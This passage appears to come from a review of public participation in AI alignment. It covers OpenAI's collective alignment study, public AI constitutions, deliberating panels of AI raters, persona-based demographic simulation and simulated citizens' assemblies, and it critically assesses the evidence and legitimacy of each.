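OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without discussing them with anyone.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If that figure is for pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed about 50% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

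Researchers and a reasoning model then turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the text. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledges that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. It also says people judged each prompt in isolation, and that better methods would give them more context and time to deliberate.

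No model was trained directly on these rankings. They could still affect OpenAI's products, since *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation. But OpenAI published no comparison of models before and after the changes, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

### Legitimacy and better behaviour

A process can make a model more legitimate without improving its answers. But in Coyne's sense, the public has authority only if the developer accepts a representative panel's decision as binding, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this. OpenAI kept the final say. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had more control over the text, but the researchers still set the rules for moderation and selection. To make the participants' decision binding, Anthropic would have had to commit in advance to using the result in its products.

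*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public constitution applies to every user, including those who disagreed with its principles. This would be true even if the public had approved it in a binding vote. Using AI to run a deliberation may also make the participants less representative, even if the process treats them fairly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI.

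For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the ten teams in OpenAI's 2023 grant programme and found that they shared several largely unstated assumptions about participation. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

### Attempts in 2026

In 2026, no developer appears to have released a model trained on the conclusions of a representative public panel. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest case, a family of models from Thomson Reuters for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company based its alignment training on the Public AI constitution, an open document that anyone can debate and help to write. The volunteers who contribute may differ greatly from the public. The company calls alignment with the document an aspiration.

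The developers also report results for Snowdon, a version of the open model Qwen3.5 that they realigned to new values. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, but its score for robustness fell from 66.7% to 42.2%. Neither change can be credited to public participation, because the developers did not compare these results with those from a constitution the company had written alone.

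In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a more deliberative process for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. A panel would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the constitution would include the main text and the minority's alternative. The same people would draft both so that the minority's version would be as well written as the main one. A developer could then have the model present both positions, use the main one by default, or refer the matter to a person.

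This would preserve the disagreements that Collective Constitutional AI filtered out. But a provision would count as contested only if the disagreement was about values, persisted after informed discussion and divided social groups. The last condition could exclude much disagreement, since people within the same group often seem to disagree.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the panel acted in good faith. They have not trained a model on such a constitution, so it is unknown whether a model could follow a document that records two answers to the same question.

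## Panels of AI raters

Developers now get much of their training feedback from language models. For subjects with checkable answers, they rely heavily on experts' labels, models' ratings or both, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A panel of AI raters can consist of different models, copies of one model, or one model playing people from different backgrounds. Panels of different models have made small gains by discussing questions with known answers. The evidence that a model can play a member of the public is much weaker.

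### Questions with known answers

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone, then the models exchanged short messages until they agreed or had completed ten rounds.

In one task, the models estimated how many disks were in a jar from 14 photographs. The groups' answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first answers (d = 0.40, where d is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation). But the typical error fell only from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. For a jar of 200 disks, an estimate of 80 or 500 would still have been typical.

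In another task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers had chosen half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Discussion brought the ratings modestly closer to the reviewers' decisions (d = 0.25). If the improvements followed a bell curve, about 60% of groups would have done better after discussion. The paper also reports effects as large as d = 6.71, but these compare averages over thousands of random resamples of the same answers, so they don't show how much a typical group gained.

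Groups of three copies of one model did not improve significantly on either task, as one would expect if copies make the same mistakes. However, on each task, the best model's own answers, averaged without discussion, beat the mixed groups. Google's model was best at counting disks and Anthropic's at judging papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue for mixed groups, saying that nobody can know in advance which model will be best, but a developer could often find out by testing each model on a few items with known answers.

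Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, also found that only mixed groups improved. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 202 yes-or-no questions about real events. Each model made a forecast, read the group's forecasts and reasoning once, and then revised its own. The researchers varied the mix of models and whether group members received the same background facts or different ones. They scored the forecasts by log loss, the penalty developers also use to train reward models, so a lower score is better.

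| Group | Facts given to members | Loss before | Loss after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

The one significant gain, of about 4%, is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. Mixed groups gained about as much when their members had the same facts as when they had different ones, so sharing facts doesn't explain the improvement. But the experiment was a poor test of sharing, because the facts did not significantly improve the accuracy of even the models' first forecasts.

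Discussion has helped in some other tests. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models gave each other feedback once, and their accuracy on a test of cultural alignment rose in 19 of 21 settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it, while a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better than when it heard only a defence of the answer, and in the other two it did no differently. Neither that experiment nor the two with mixed groups tested whether training a model on the verdicts would improve it.

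### Questions without a known answer

Discussion among copies of one model adds little accuracy but can still change their judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the morality of actions such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, then in groups of two or three copies that discussed them for six rounds.

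In groups, all six models rated such direct harm as more acceptable, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale were about 1.8 times as high after discussion. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, did not change significantly.

Human groups also become more utilitarian, and a recent study suggests this is because they pay more attention to consequences. The cause seemed to vary among the models. GPT-4.1, for example, mainly became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefits were large. If a developer used groups of models to label answers about ethics, discussion could push the labels in one direction, and the developer would have no answer key to check whether the labels had improved.

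Keshmirian and colleagues compared the groups with models that rated alone, so the difference might come from writing for six rounds rather than from reading what other copies wrote. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran the missing control on policy questions. They had models play South Korean citizens in groups of six, with three on each side of an issue. Over three rounds, 35–50% of the simulated citizens changed sides. When the researchers repeated the exercise but showed each citizen only its own earlier messages, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as before for five of the six models.

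The transcripts of such discussions can be misleadingly good. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, covering 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. Two thirds of the runs included a discussion, and these scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll.

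Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether a group's members connect reasons to policies in a consistent way. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate and how closely their policy rankings correlate. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

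If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, their score is 0.2. People who disagree about everything can still score 1 if they disagree as much about the policies as about the considerations.

The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies but by about 0.029 in the AI groups, even when the prompt described good deliberation in detail. The AI agents' opinions started about a third as far apart as people's. Five identical agents would score a perfect 1 before discussing anything, so a group that starts with similar opinions may have less room to improve.

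A pilot tried to fix the lack of diversity by giving agents viewpoints taken from real participants' survey answers. The agents' opinions started further apart than people's, but the index still did not rise. The prompt told the agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. The pilot included only 60 discussions on three topics, so it is weak evidence that diversity can't help.

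### Whether a persona can represent a group member

A persona is a description, such as "a Black woman aged 35", that a prompt tells a model to adopt. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared how 23 open models and 971 people rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best.

With personas, the models trained to follow instructions matched White raters and men slightly better, but Black raters, Asian raters and women less well. The match worsened most on offensiveness. For Black raters, it worsened by the equivalent of moving about 30% of the model's predicted ratings one step further from the real ones on a five-point scale.

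The personas seem to have triggered stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found texts 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were close to average, but a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Each text had only about six human ratings, so the figures for any group on a single text are rough, but the pattern held when the researchers used other measures.

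Personas from the same group also disagree with each other less than real people do. Jang and colleagues gave 640 South Korean personas questions from national surveys. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. With the study's main model, the personas got the direction of differences between groups right in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

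Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, got better results by asking models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to answer as a member of one of those groups. They compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 people from each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

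This standard is lower than it sounds, because the average of so few labels can easily be off by 20 percentage points. Collecting more labels from women would keep reducing the error, but asking the same model again helped only a little. Still, the model's estimates were better than individual people's predictions of a group's opinion, so a developer with a very small budget might do better to ask a model.

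The two findings are compatible because estimating a group's average opinion is easier than reproducing the spread of its members' opinions. Amin and colleagues also studied gender, while the largest losses in Occhipinti and colleagues' study were for Black raters. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, which are often the hardest for developers to recruit. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes a compromise in which researchers use some human labels to correct a model's estimates for each group.

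### Training on a simulated citizens' assembly

In 2025, a research team used personas to change a language model's preferences, a technique it called utility control. The team wrote questions about which of two outcomes was preferable, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, ethnicity, occupation, income and state. A large Llama model then played each person and chose an outcome.

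The researchers trained a smaller Llama model to choose each outcome as often as the six personas had. If four of the six preferred the first outcome, the model learned to choose it 67% of the time. They tested the model on 2,550 other questions, counting an answer as correct if it matched the majority of that question's personas. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a simulated panel's preferences, but not that those preferences match the public's, because the researchers used the same simulation to produce the training and test labels. The training and test questions also drew on the same 373 outcomes, so the model had probably seen most of the test outcomes in other pairings.

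The word "assembly" is also misleading, since the personas voted without discussion. The researchers randomly assigned each persona to the Democrats or the Republicans, so party was unrelated to ethnicity or state, unlike among real Americans. In the prompt, they also told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. These choices could change how the majority votes on political questions even if real people's opinions stayed the same.

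Adding discussion might not make a simulation more realistic. Jang and colleagues recreated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 personas from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real participants who took a side, 57% initially wanted to resume construction. Among the personas, the figure ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. The real panel's support for resuming construction barely changed during the three-day discussion, from 59.3% to 59.2%. In the simulations, most personas ended up wanting to halt construction with all six models.

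The personas also discounted one another's arguments, changing sides less often when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when it had no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as if the persona had written it earlier, 81–93% of the personas changed sides. An AI panel may therefore be a poor guide to how people would influence one another.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models personas based on the 526 participants in America in One Room. The real participants' hostility towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.21 points over the event. After the personas read a balanced briefing, GPT-5.1's became 0.50 points more hostile, those of three other models became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

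This comparison is not entirely fair, because the participants also spent a weekend talking to one another and questioning experts. A more informative test replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as gardening and the history of pasta. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points among the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than three times the drop among people after a weekend of political discussion. A change of opinion in a simulation is therefore not good evidence that the personas learned from the arguments.

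Better simulations could fix some of these errors but would still lack authority in Coyne's sense, which requires a binding decision by randomly chosen members of the public. When personas replace people, no member of the public can take part, raise an objection the developer had not thought of, or complain that a persona misrepresents them. The developer writes the prompts and can run the vote again if it dislikes the result. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would only be evidence of what the public would decide. Amin and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic about AI raters, also say that people remain indispensable where legitimacy and participation matter.

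Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider. A developer could show these arguments to human raters before they label contested answers. The personas would not need to represent anyone accurately, although the discussions might still leave out arguments that real people would make.
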